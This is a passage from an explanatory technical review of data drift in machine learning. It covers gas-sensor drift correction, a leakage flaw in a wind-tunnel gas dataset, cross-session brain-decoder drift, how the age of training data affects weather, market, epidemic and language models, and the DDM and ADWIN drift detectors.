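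Subtracting each batch's average can fail to correct drift when the mix of gases also changes. Suppose a sensor reads 10 for ammonia and 20 for ethanol, each with random error of standard deviation 2, and the calibration batch has equal amounts of both. After subtraction, the two gases are centered at −5 and +5, and the classifier puts its boundary at 0. Now drift adds 6 to every reading. If the new batch is also half ammonia, subtracting its average of 21 returns the gases to −5 and +5. If it is 90% ethanol, the average is 25, and ethanol is centered at +1. The classifier then mistakes about 31% of the ethanol for ammonia, even though the drift was a constant offset. A batch's average depends on both the gases it contains and the state of the sensor, and the two effects are hard to separate without labels.

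Aligning each gas separately avoids this problem if the method can tell which readings belong to which gas. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation*, do it as follows:

1. Neural networks compute features from several labelled early batches and from the unlabelled drifted batch.
2. Classifiers, one for each early batch, assign every drifted reading a probability for each gas, such as 0.7 for ethanol and 0.3 for acetone.
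3. For each gas, the method averages the features of the early readings with that label. It also averages the features of the drifted readings, weighted by their probability for that gas.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the two averages together for every gas, while they still classify the early readings correctly.

The quantity that training minimises is

classification error on early batches + λ · (distance between the averages + disagreement among the classifiers)

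where λ sets the importance of alignment. The method takes the averages after a nonlinear mapping of the features, so matching them also matches the shape of the distributions. The mean accuracy was 83.20% on the 2012 dataset and 93.96% on 30 months of data from the group's own electronic nose.

The second step is weak because its probabilities come from classifiers that drift has already made less accurate. If they misclassify most of the drifted ethanol readings as acetone, the training pulls the ethanol features towards those of acetone. Zheng and Paiva found the same problem in self-training, where a classifier labels new readings and retrains on its most confident predictions. Even with a confidence threshold of 99%, self-training did worse than no adaptation.

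Alignment also usually can't start without a whole batch of drifted readings. Of the 22 earlier methods that Dong and colleagues tabulate, only three learn from unlabelled readings one at a time. Their method does this with a spiking neural network, which passes information as discrete pulses and strengthens or weakens each connection based on when the pulses occur. It outperformed the 2012 ensemble, component correction and a recent alignment method on the 2012 dataset. However, the comparison includes only each method's result on its best gas, so it gives little information about the gases that are hard to identify.

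### When drift gives away the answer

Drift can also make a classifier look better than it is. In 2013, Vergara and colleagues published a second dataset, with 18,000 recordings of ten gases made over 16 months by 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, with the gas released after the first 20. Dennler and colleagues used the recording times in the file names to show that the laboratory had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, rather than in random order.

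Because the sensors drifted between blocks, their baseline indicated when a recording was made, which nearly determined the gas. Dennler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Using only the first tenth of a second of each recording, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, the classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

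The usual precaution is to subtract the first reading of each recording from all later ones. With this correction, accuracy was at chance at the start, but it was clearly above chance again by the fifth second and reached about 80% at 35 seconds, just before the sensors responded fully to the gas. The sensors also drift within a recording, and the form of this drift differed between blocks too.

Dennler and colleagues then looked for the part of the data with the least drift. They kept three gases from blocks close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most, and used a board with a steadier baseline. After they subtracted the first reading, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas was released, as it should, and then rose to slightly above 60%. This is far below the near-perfect scores on the full dataset, although three gases should be easier to tell apart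 than ten. Part of the gap may instead come from the position of the steadier board, which stood to one side of the airflow and probably received less gas.

At least 17 publications had used the wind-tunnel data to benchmark gas classifiers, and Dennler and colleagues consider it very likely that such studies overestimate accuracy. The size of the overestimate in any one study is unknown, because the classifier could have used the gas response, the recording date or both. Splitting the data differently would not solve the problem, because a random split puts recordings from the same block into both training and test sets, and a split by date can leave whole gases out of the training set. The order of the gases has to be randomised during recording.

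The critique concerns only the 2013 dataset, but the scores of Schaller and colleagues show that random splits also overstate classifier performance on the 2012 data. An accuracy near 100% on either dataset, measured with a random split, is therefore weak evidence of how well an installed sensor would work a year later.

### Why a brain decoder fails on later days

Electrodes implanted in the brain pick up spikes, the electrical pulses of nearby neurons. A decoder translates the spike counts into an intended movement, such as the velocity of a cursor, which can let a paralysed person control a computer or a robotic arm. Each input to the decoder is called a unit, which is a single neuron or, if the software does not separate neurons, everything one electrode picks up.

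Le, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SPINT*, name three sources of change in brain recordings: the electrodes shift, the electrical properties of the surrounding tissue change, and the brain adapts. As a result, some units disappear and new ones appear. Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Association Profile Conditioning in a Set-Temporal Transformer for Cross-Session Intracortical Motor Decoding* that other units remain but change their association with movement. An ageing gas array keeps its 16 sensors, but in a brain recording the number of inputs can change from day to day, and the same electrode may record different neurons.

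Researchers usually score decoders by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a decoder that always predicts the average movement, and negative for one that does worse than that. Zhang, Mo and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks on earlier sessions from two monkeys and applied them unchanged to later ones. R² was 0.01 for one monkey 120 to 138 days after the last training session, and −0.14 for the other after only 8 to 11 days. When the researchers continued training the networks on 32 labelled trials from each new day, these values rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

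The near-zero scores were due partly to drift in the brain and partly to the software, which identified the neurons anew in every session, so input 17 on one day had no connection with input 17 on another. But decoders also fail when the inputs are fixed electrodes. In FALCON, a public benchmark for decoding on later days, a recurrent network trained on one early session reached an R² between −0.60 and 0.09 on the benchmark's three movement datasets. Networks of the same kind trained with labels from the later days reached between 0.44 and 0.75.

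### What unlabelled brain activity cannot show

Le and colleagues built a decoder that accepts any number of units in any order. It infers an identity for each unit from its activity in a few unlabelled trials, with no further training. This works if units with similar activity play similar roles in movement, which may not be true. Suppose a unit fires 10 + 5 cos θ spikes per second, where θ is the direction of a reach, so it fires most for reaches to the right. Months later, it fires 10 − 5 cos θ and prefers the left. If the animal reaches equally often to eight evenly spaced targets, both formulas give the same eight firing rates in a different order. The unit's statistics are unchanged, but the decoder now treats its activity for leftward reaches as activity for rightward ones.

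The change might still show in how the unit's activity varies with that of other units, but not if the whole population changes together. For example, activity for the eight reach targets may form a ring of eight clusters. If an alignment method rotates the ring by two targets, the overall distribution is exactly the same as before, but every decoded reach points 90 degrees away from the true one, and the R² for the endpoints is −1.

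Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces*, compared ways of aligning neural activity across sessions on seven monkey datasets. They trained a decoder on one session and kept it fixed, while an alignment step mapped the activity from each later session into the space the decoder was trained on. Aligning the overall distributions gave a mean R² of 0.257, no better than the 0.265 without alignment. Aligning the activity for each target separately raised it to 0.476 and cut the share of tests with a negative R² from about 42% to 6.8%. Three older alignment methods had mean scores between −0.10 and 0.09, with negative values in about half the tests, although one of them was slightly ahead on a wrist-force dataset.

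This method needs the target of each trial on the new day, but not the recorded movements. The targets are known when a computer cues the movements, but not when a person moves a cursor freely, a limit that Zhao, Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

Zhang, Mo and colleagues use labelled trials directly. For two-dimensional movements, they fit each unit's firing rate with the formula

rate = b + a cos θ + d sin θ

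and pass a, b, d and the strength of the tuning, √(a² + d²), to a network whose weights stay fixed. With 32 labelled trials per new session, this reached an R² of 0.78 in one monkey and 0.81 in the other. A version that used only the unlabelled activity from the same trials reached 0.40 and 0.58. When the researchers shuffled the fitted values among units, the scores fell to 0.00 and 0.03, so the network was relying on each unit's own tuning. Eight labelled trials were enough for 0.75 and 0.77.

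Labels did not help as much everywhere. On FALCON, the two approaches compare as follows:

| R² on later days | Monkey, arm muscles | Monkey, fingers | Human, robotic arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no adaptation | −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Le and colleagues, unlabelled trials | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Zhang, Mo and colleagues, labelled trials | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

### What 39 earlier sessions added

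These methods try to keep an old decoder working. Someone who has labelled data from today could instead discard the old sessions and train only on the new ones. *NeuroLens* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the old sessions are still useful. The network trains without labels by predicting its own internal representation of the next moment of brain activity. It recognises units by statistics such as firing rate and how closely their activity follows the rest of the population.

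The data came from one mouse that learned, over three months, to turn a wheel towards the side on which an image appeared. Lyu and colleagues pretrained the network on the first 39 daily sessions and kept the last 14 for testing. On five of those 14, chosen at random, they compared the pretrained network with the same network started from random parameters. Both trained on the first 20% of the day's trials (about 73 in an average session of 366), used the next 10% to decide when to stop training, and were tested on the remaining 70%. The movement score is the average R² for five measures, such as wheel speed and paw speed, and the choice score is the accuracy in telling left from right decisions.

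| Session | Movement, target day only | Movement, with 39 earlier sessions | Choice, target day only | Choice, with 39 earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 22 May | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 24 May | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 30 May | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 9 June | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Pretraining raised the movement score in all five sessions, by 0.046 to 0.094. The mean gain of 0.076 is about a fifth of the score without pretraining. The gain was at least as large 23 days after pretraining ended as it was one day after. Choice accuracy improved in four sessions and fell by 0.22 in the other.

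This is good evidence that the archive helped with movement in this mouse, but five sessions from one animal cannot show how general the effect is. The mouse was also still learning the task, so the changes in its brain activity reflect both learning and electrode drift, and Lyu and colleagues say their analyses do not fully separate the two. The comparison used only one amount of fresh data. The archive's advantage should shrink as the number of labelled trials from the target day grows, by the reasoning about means in the previous section.

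A second experiment varied the number of past sessions used for pretraining. With the pretrained network frozen and only a linear decoder fitted to each new day, pretraining on the 5 most recent sessions gave a movement R² of 0.32, and pretraining on all 39 gave 0.35. Choice accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.78. The 34 additional sessions were all older than those five, so old recordings still helped, though five sessions were enough for most of the movement performance.

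Lyu and colleagues also entered the finger-movement task in FALCON, where most of the test days came three to four weeks after the last training day. Without any data from the new days, their network reached an R² of 0.16. It reached 0.44 after rescaling each channel with unlabelled activity from the first tenth of each new session, and 0.53 after further training with labels from the same tenth. The 0.44 is well above the 0.26 of Le and colleagues, but it relied partly on labels, because Lyu and colleagues chose which stage of training to keep by its R² on the calibration data from the new days, which can't be calculated without the recorded movements.

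## How much does the age of training data matter in practice?

The mouse recordings that helped to decode later sessions were at most a few months old. Weather archives go back decades, and researchers have used them, along with share prices, case counts and web text, to measure how useful older data are. They run two kinds of experiment that are easy to confuse. In one, they freeze a model and test it on later and later data. In the other, they keep the test period fixed and compare models trained on different past years.

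A freezing experiment mixes the age of the training data with the difficulty of the test period unless it also tests a model trained on more recent data. Suppose the manager of the office building trains a demand model at the end of 2018, and its typical error is 5 kilowatts in 2019 and 8 in 2021. If a model trained on data up to the end of 2020 has an error of 7 kilowatts in 2021, the older training data account for only 1 of the 3 kilowatts of added error. The other 2 may arise because demand was harder to predict in 2021, perhaps because tenants came in on irregular days.

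Testing every model on the same period prevents differences between test periods from affecting the comparison. But training sets from different years also differ in size and measurement quality, so a gap between two models may not come from age. Studies of hospital records and of financial models retrained every year use both fixed and varying test periods.

### Watching frozen models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, froze models on 32 datasets from four industries. The tasks were to predict the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, delays to patients' examinations at four hospital facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the next day's closing price of 11 large US shares. On each dataset they tried ridge regression (a linear method), a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They measured ageing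 as follows:

1. Choose a random deployment date and train a model on the year of data before it.
2. Measure its mean squared error on test data from the time of training.
3. Choose a random age, up to half the length of the series, and measure the error again on data from that many days later.
4. Divide the later error by the earlier one.

A ratio of 1 means the model's typical error has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has grown by 41%. The researchers ran 20,000 of these simulated deployments and plotted the ratio against the model's age. They left out series with abrupt changes and kept only combinations in which the model predicted well at first, with a cross-validated R² between 0.7 and 0.9.

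Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of cases. Each case is one of four model types on one of 32 datasets, which makes 128 cases, so 91% is 116 or 117 of them. The experiment did not sample models in use, so the figure is not the share of all machine-learning models that get worse over time, though many people quote it that way. Airports supply 60 of the 128 cases and share prices another 44, and four models on the same series are not independent tests. Vela and colleagues also do not state how large a rise in error counts as degradation, so the 91% does not separate mild cases from severe ones.

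In some cases, a model's error rose slowly after training and sometimes fell again. In others, it stayed near its starting level for a long time and then rose sharply. On one weather series, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error climbed, while ridge regression on the same data stayed accurate for several years. In other cases, the median error stayed low while the gap between good and bad deployments widened, which an average would hide.

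Some errors rose and fell once a year, even for flight delays and patients' waiting times, where the data showed no visible seasons. On the Basel data, a neural network trained on three months had higher error peaks and a stronger yearly cycle than one trained on a full year. A model trained only on spring data is outside its training range by autumn and back within it the following spring, although it is then a year older.

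In a truly stationary series, a frozen model's expected error would stop changing once the test data were far enough in time from the training data to be independent of it. A lasting rise in error therefore requires some change in the distribution. Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from drift and caused by the models and not the data. They checked that the target had no abrupt changes, but a target can look steady while its relation to the inputs changes.

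Their results show that the same drift can ruin one model without harming another. For example, a random forest predicts averages of the targets it trained on, so it cannot forecast a share price above the highest one in its training year, whereas a linear model can. This may partly explain why the researchers found explosive ageing even in series with moderate, predictable growth.

Share prices also show how a harder test period can look like ageing. When a share's price doubles, its daily moves in dollars tend to roughly double too. Even a newly trained forecast of its closing price would then have about four times the squared error, so the ratio would be about 4 without any loss from old data. Random deployment dates do not remove this effect, because older models are, on average, tested on later dates.

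Weather offers a much longer record for testing a model that is frozen after training. *GraphCast* is a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the global weather up to ten days ahead. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) contains its forecasts for 1979 to 2024, and the average error of the two-day forecasts shows no significant trend from 1980 to 2023. But most of those years were in the network's training data, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence about how accuracy changes after the training cutoff.

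### Ten old years, ten recent years or all 37

Weather is the best domain for testing the effect of varying the training years, because its archive is long and consistent. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model, and ERA5 uses the same version of that model throughout.

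Cheon, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, trained the same type of neural network on ERA5 data from 1980–1989, from 2006–2015 and from all of 1979–2015. They used a coarse grid with cells about 280 kilometres wide at the equator and tested every model on forecasts for 2018. The network predicts the next day's average weather, and they made longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in.

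The main measure is z500, the geopotential at a pressure of 500 hectopascals, which is roughly half the pressure at sea level and occurs about 5.5 kilometres up. Meteorologists use z500 to follow the large-scale pressure pattern. Dividing an error in z500 by 9.8 gives the error in the height of that pressure level, in metres.

| Training years | z500, day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 7 | Surface temperature, day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 |
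|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 80.92 | 224.61 | 369.28 | 474.75 | 0.72 °C | 1.15 °C | 2.31 °C |
| 2006–2015 | 60.67 | 178.15 | 326.03 | 443.33 | 0.64 °C | 1.05 °C | 1.90 °C |
| 1979–2015 | 48.23 | 151.46 | 300.41 | 465.39 | 0.49 °C | 0.79 °C | 1.58 °C |

Training on the recent decade gave lower error than training on the old one at every lead time. On the first day, z500 error was 25% lower, at about 6.2 metres instead of 8.3. Adding the 27 older years to the recent decade lowered the first-day error by another 21%. The older years reduced the network's variance by more than they increased its bias towards past conditions.

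Cheon and colleagues conclude that the total amount of data matters more than climate change within it. In the one exception among their results, the model trained only on the recent decade had a lower error for z500 on day 7 (443) than the model trained on the full record (465). This difference may be chance, since the comparison uses a single test year.

The same work also shows how short of examples the network was. A daily average normally runs from midnight to midnight. For all the models in the table, Cheon and colleagues added averages over 24-hour windows starting 6, 12 and 18 hours later, which gives four examples per day. When trained on the full record without the extra windows, the network had a first-day z500 error of 61.16, nearly the same as when trained on the recent decade with them. Both training sets have about 14,000 examples. The old decade with the extra windows has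 just as many but gave a much larger error, so the number of examples does not fully explain the results.

### Adding a few recent years

In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained four versions of the model on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then compared the versions' forecasts for 2021. Training up to the end of 2020 gave more accurate z500 forecasts than stopping in 2017. Even without the latest three years of data, the version that stopped in 2017 was still competitive in 2021 with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

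Lam and colleagues speculate that the newer data let the model capture recent weather trends. Their experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of more data, because the version with the latest cutoff was trained on 42 years of data instead of 39.

A Canadian experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of recency. A forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and each weather service produces its own. Canada's service upgraded its analysis system in July 2019 and again in December 2021, so it had only two and a half years of consistent data from the 2019 version. Subich (2025) continued training GraphCast on those years in *Efficient Fine-Tuning of 37-Level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis*. As a control, Subich ran the same fine-tuning on ERA5 data from the same dates. Subich then tested each version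 on 2023, comparing its forecasts with analyses from the same source as its starting data.

| Version of GraphCast | z500 error, day 1 | z500 error, day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, starting from ERA5 | 47.69 | 745.49 |
| Fine-tuned on ERA5, 2019–2021 | 43.52 | 809.93 |
| Unmodified, starting from Canadian analyses | 83.54 | 795.80 |
| Fine-tuned on Canadian analyses, 2019–2021 | 50.88 | 779.26 |

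With Canadian analyses, the unmodified model's first-day error was 75% higher than with ERA5. Most of this increase came from the change in records, much as a new sensor changes the readings from a building, and not from the age of the training data, since the year and the model were the same in both cases. Fine-tuning removed most of the increase and brought the error below the 57.81 of Canada's own physics-based forecast.

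The ERA5 control shows the effect of fine-tuning on recent years when the records stay the same. The first-day error fell by 9%, but the tenth-day error rose by 9%, close to the 836 from always forecasting the seasonal average. The gains were mostly confined to the first three days, and fine-tuning used forecasts no longer than that. Subich attributes the later losses to overfitting, since two and a half years contain far fewer weather situations than the 39 years in the original training. A version that skipped the last stage of fine-tuning, on three-day forecasts, lost less accuracy by day 10, with an error of 783.79.

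### Warming, better observations or more data?

In these experiments, a year of recent weather data is more useful than a year of old data, but the results point to different reasons. The most obvious possible reason is climate change. GraphCast's inputs include neither the year nor the composition of the atmosphere, so it can only learn one average relation for the whole training period.

Some AI weather and climate models lag behind the warming climate. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) examined northern winter temperatures over land in two AI weather models for 2020–2025 and one AI climate model for 1996–2010. The predictions were too cold and resembled temperatures from 15 to 20 years earlier. The weather models' cold bias was strongest on the hottest days, which were rare in their training data, and the climate model's was largest in the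 places and seasons that had warmed the most. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares a larger set of AI weather and climate models, all trained on data from 1979–2014. Most predicted temperatures for 2015–2024 that were too low, although some generalized to that decade better than others.

Better observations are another possible explanation. ERA5 goes back to 1940, but according to *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025), current models train only on data from 1979 onwards, when global satellite monitoring sharply improved the observations, especially in the Southern Hemisphere. Their quality kept improving after that. Where observations are sparse, a reanalysis depends more on its physics-based model, so a network trained on the early years partly learns the behaviour of that model instead of the atmosphere's. Subich cites the developers of another AI model, ArchesWeather, who found a shift in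 ERA5 after 2000 and got better forecasts by favouring later years in training. They attributed the shift to improvements in the observing system.

Subich's control experiment helps distinguish the effect of gradual warming from that of better observations. The version that continued training on 2019–2021 data improved its five-day forecasts within those years and kept part of the gain in 2022 and 2023. It did not improve forecasts for the period just before 2019, which was also absent from the fine-tuning data. If gradual warming explained the gain, those forecasts should have improved too, since 2018 resembles 2019–2021 more than it resembles an average of the previous four decades. Better observations would explain the lack of improvement, because the analyses for 2018 did not yet include data from instruments that came into use later. Subich considers this weak evidence for the role of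 observations, and a few years of forecasts from one model can hardly support a stronger conclusion.

The decade experiment of Cheon and colleagues suggests that climate change and poorer old data may affect different quantities. In z500, the old decade's disadvantage was greatest on day 1, at 25%, and shrank to 7% by day 7. In surface temperature, it grew from 0.08 °C on day 1 to 0.41 °C on day 7. A network that learned a colder climate would be expected to show a growing temperature error, because each forecast starts from today's warm atmosphere and each step can pull it towards the colder climate of the 1980s. The large first-day error in z500 is more consistent with poorer training data. However, the experiment was not designed to separate these effects, and temperature errors can grow with lead time for other reasons.

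Fine-tuning on a short recent period may also help the model by teaching it the effects of conditions it does not receive as inputs. GraphCast receives no data on ocean temperatures, sea ice or land use. These change slowly, so a model fine-tuned on the last two years may learn the effects of their current state, which would hold at least for a while. These gains would fade sooner than gains from better observations.

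### Long records first, recent years last

Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, describe ECMWF's first AI model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead. They first trained it on ERA5 from 1979 to 2024, except for 2007–2011, and then fine-tuned it on 2015–2024, with ECMWF's operational analyses replacing ERA5 from 2020 on. The long period provides variety, which matters because some of the patterns that make such long forecasts possible occur only a few times a year. The recent period brings the model closer to the present climate and to the analyses it will start from in daily use.

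ERA5 has a known systematic temperature error in the lower stratosphere between 2000 and 2006, so Schloer and colleagues also replaced the upper levels for those years with a corrected version. Like the correction of the office building's roof sensor, this let the network train on old data without learning the error.

Schloer and colleagues wanted to test on several years without giving up the newest data for training, so they held out 2007–2011, from the middle of the record. This measures how well the model fills a gap between years it trained on, which is easier than extrapolating into the future. They therefore also entered a version trained only on ERA5 in a live forecasting competition from August 2025 to February 2026, where it scored slightly better than ECMWF's physics-based system for the third and fourth weeks ahead.

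A model's inputs change once it is in use, however well it was trained. Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* that weather services keep upgrading their analysis systems while the climate changes, and that retraining for every upgrade is expensive. Daily forecasts can't use the ERA5 reanalysis instead, because even its preliminary version appears about five days late.

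Their method leaves the forecasting model frozen and adjusts its starting state, searching for a small change to the analysis that makes the model's short forecast agree better with observations. Across five AI models, this removed much of the short-range accuracy loss that came from starting from analyses other than ERA5. But the search used observations from up to six hours after the forecast's starting time, so part of the gain comes from extra information rather than a better match to the training data.

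### Twelve training histories for share prices

In weather, the laws of physics stay the same, so decades-old data still describe roughly the right relation. Markets offer no such guarantee. Chalvatzis, whose comparison of past training periods came up earlier, forecast the returns of up to 1,000 US shares over the next 5 to 120 minutes with a small transformer, a network that lets the shares' features influence one another. Only the training history varied. There were four ways to choose months from the past:

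- the latest months in a row
- months drawn at random with equal probability
- months drawn at random with a preference for recent ones, so that the probability halves for every six months of age
- the same preference for recent months, but with three past periods instead of one to decide how long to train

Each came in sizes of 6, 12 and 24 months, which gives twelve histories. Chalvatzis retrained all twelve models from scratch every month from January 2025 to October 2026, for 264 final models in total. The score is 100 times the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the shares, after removing the part of each return that common factors such as the whole market explain.

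| Forecast horizon | Best training history | Its score | Score for the latest 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 months, mostly recent | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| 10 minutes | 6 months, mostly recent | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| 15 minutes | 6 months, mostly recent | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 20 minutes | 12 months, mostly recent, three validation periods | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| 25 minutes | 24 months, mostly recent, three validation periods | 1.08 | 0.92 |
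| 30 minutes | 24 months, mostly recent, three validation periods | 1.09 | 0.76 |
| 60 minutes | 24 months, equal probability | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 120 minutes | 12 months, equal probability | 0.76 | 0.61 |

In the table, forecasts further ahead seem to benefit from longer and older histories, but this pattern does not hold within every method. Models trained on the most recent consecutive months never did best with 24 months of data, while models trained on months drawn with equal probability did best with 24 months even for 5-minute forecasts.

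The differences are also uncertain. At the 5-minute horizon, the best history beat the latest six months in 13 of 22 months, with an average gain of 0.58 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.23. Chalvatzis gives intervals for five comparisons, and only one interval lies entirely above zero, for 24 months of data at the 30-minute horizon. Averaging the forecasts of all twelve models beat the best single model at 15, 20 and 25 minutes, which is useful when the best history is not known in advance.

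Chalvatzis makes no causal claim about recency, and the design would not support one. For the three random methods, larger samples also covered a longer stretch of the past, so size and age changed together. The method with three validation periods chose its training length differently from the others. All models shared one random starting point, so the effect of chance in training is unknown.

The forecast period mattered much more than the choice of training history. At 5 minutes, the average score of all twelve models was 3.72 in the first half of 2025, 0.28 in the second half, and 1.01 in 2026 up to October. Over the whole period, the best and worst histories differed by only 0.90. Every model was retrained each month with the latest data, so stale training data are unlikely to have caused the drop. In an experiment that froze its models in early 2025, the same drop would have looked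 like severe ageing.

### COVID-19 cases in Ontario

Patterns in epidemic case counts can change even faster. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, used 190 weekly counts of confirmed COVID-19 cases in Ontario, from January 2020 to October 2023. They divided the series into three periods, with breaks at the start of March in 2021 and 2022, and forecast the two weeks after the last period. They compared training on the last period alone, on the last two, and on all three.

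The study tested ARIMA, a classical model that predicts a series from its own past values and errors, and XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees. Both had their lowest percentage error when trained on the last period alone. XGBoost did especially badly when the second period was added to the last. The second period is newer than the first, so the loss in accuracy did not simply grow with the age of the data.

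Zou and colleagues suggest that older data can make forecasts worse if transmission, surveillance or policy was very different when the data were collected. Weekly counts depend on how many people get tested as well as how many are ill, so the same count in 2021 and 2023 can reflect epidemics of different sizes. A tree-based method is vulnerable to this because it learns what tends to follow a count of a given size. But the comparison rests on one two-week forecast of one series, and the researchers chose the periods in hindsight. It gives one example of harm from old data and no estimate of how often such harm occurs.

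### A comparison with language models

Language models show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text in three large collections. They measured how much worse each model predicted another year's text than a model trained on that year. This excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and it grew faster when models predicted later text than when they predicted earlier text. Models trained on only the last five years of text usually predicted the next year's web pages and biomedical articles better than models trained on all text up to that point, but they had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling old text less often as it ages rather than discarding it.

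## How can a change in the data be detected?

The experiments in the previous section measured the effect of old data in hindsight, but someone running a model has to notice a change while it is happening. A drift detector monitors a stream of numbers, such as a model's errors or inputs, and raises an alarm when the newest ones no longer resemble the earlier ones. It can raise a false alarm, miss a change or find it late. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases delays and misses.

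### Watching the model's errors

In *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) for classifiers. It assumes that in a stable stream a learner's error rate falls or stays level, so a clear rise points to a change. It works as follows:

1. After each prediction, once the true label is known, compute the error rate p over all i predictions so far and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
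2. Keep the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, and call them p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2 · s_min, give a warning and start storing examples.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3 · s_min, raise the alarm and train a new model on the stored examples. If the error falls back first, treat the warning as false.

Suppose the office manager's model for peak hours was wrong in 20% of its first 1,000 hours. Then s is 0.013, the warning level is 0.225 and the alarm level is 0.238. If the error rate jumps to 40%, the warning comes after about 68 hours and the alarm after about 147. After 10,000 stable hours, the same jump takes about 418 hours to cause an alarm, because the average includes many more old predictions. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a later variant, RDDM, which discards the oldest predictions and so finds changes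 earlier.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial streams with known changes. In one, the two classes swapped places halfway through, which is about the easiest change to detect. Detection cut a neural network's final error rate from 49% to 2%, but it cut that of a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, only from 13% to 12%. DDM correctly raised no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time.

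DDM was also used to choose training data for predicting electricity prices in New South Wales. On the last day of the record, a decision tree trained on the period that DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 18.7% for one trained on all the data and 12.5% for one trained on the last year. That day has only 48 half-hour periods, so these rates correspond to 5, 9 and 6 mistakes. Over the last week, the difference between training on DDM's selection and training on all the data was smaller, with error rates of 19.9% and 23.5%.

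### Comparing two windows

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) compares older values with newer ones directly. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007 in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*. The values must lie between 0 and 1. They can be errors, with 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, or rescaled sensor readings. For each new value, the algorithm does the following:

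1. Add the value to the window.
2. Split the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values, and compare the two averages.
3. If the averages differ by at least ε for any split, drop values from the old end of the window and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, wait for the next value.

The threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

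The confidence parameter δ limits false alarms. If the values are independent and their mean has not changed, the probability that the window shrinks at any given step is at most δ. The n inside the logarithm raises the threshold to allow for the many splits the algorithm tests.

For two halves of 500 values and δ = 0.002, m is 250 and ln(4 · 1,000/0.002) is 14.5, so ε is √(14.5/500), or about 0.17. If the values are error rates, ADWIN drops the old half only after a rise of about 17 percentage points, for example from 20% to 37%. For temperatures between −20 and 40 °C, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.17 is about 10 °C, so ADWIN would not detect that a roof sensor had begun reading two degrees too high.

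More data lower the threshold, so ADWIN can find a small change after enough new values arrive. The next table shows roughly how many values must arrive after a change before the gap reaches the threshold, if 10,000 values came before the change.

| Rise in error rate | δ = 0.002 | δ = 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 215 | 275 |
| 0.10 | 923 | 1,206 |
| 0.05 | 5,260 | 7,855 |

The smaller δ lowers the limit on false alarms from one in 500 steps to one in 50,000, but makes the detection delay 28% to 49% longer. Halving the size of the change has a much larger effect, making the delay more than four times as long. With hourly predictions, 5,260 values take seven months to collect.

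ADWIN needs about 225 values to detect a rise of 0.20 after 1,000 stable values, while DDM needs 147. After 10,000 stable values, ADWIN is about twice as fast as DDM because it can separate the new values from the old ones.

Bifet and Gavaldà also give a threshold that depends on the variance σ² of the values in the window:

ε = √( (2/m) · σ² · ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2n/δ)

For a window with an error rate of 5%, this lowers the threshold for two halves of 500 from 0.17 to 0.11.

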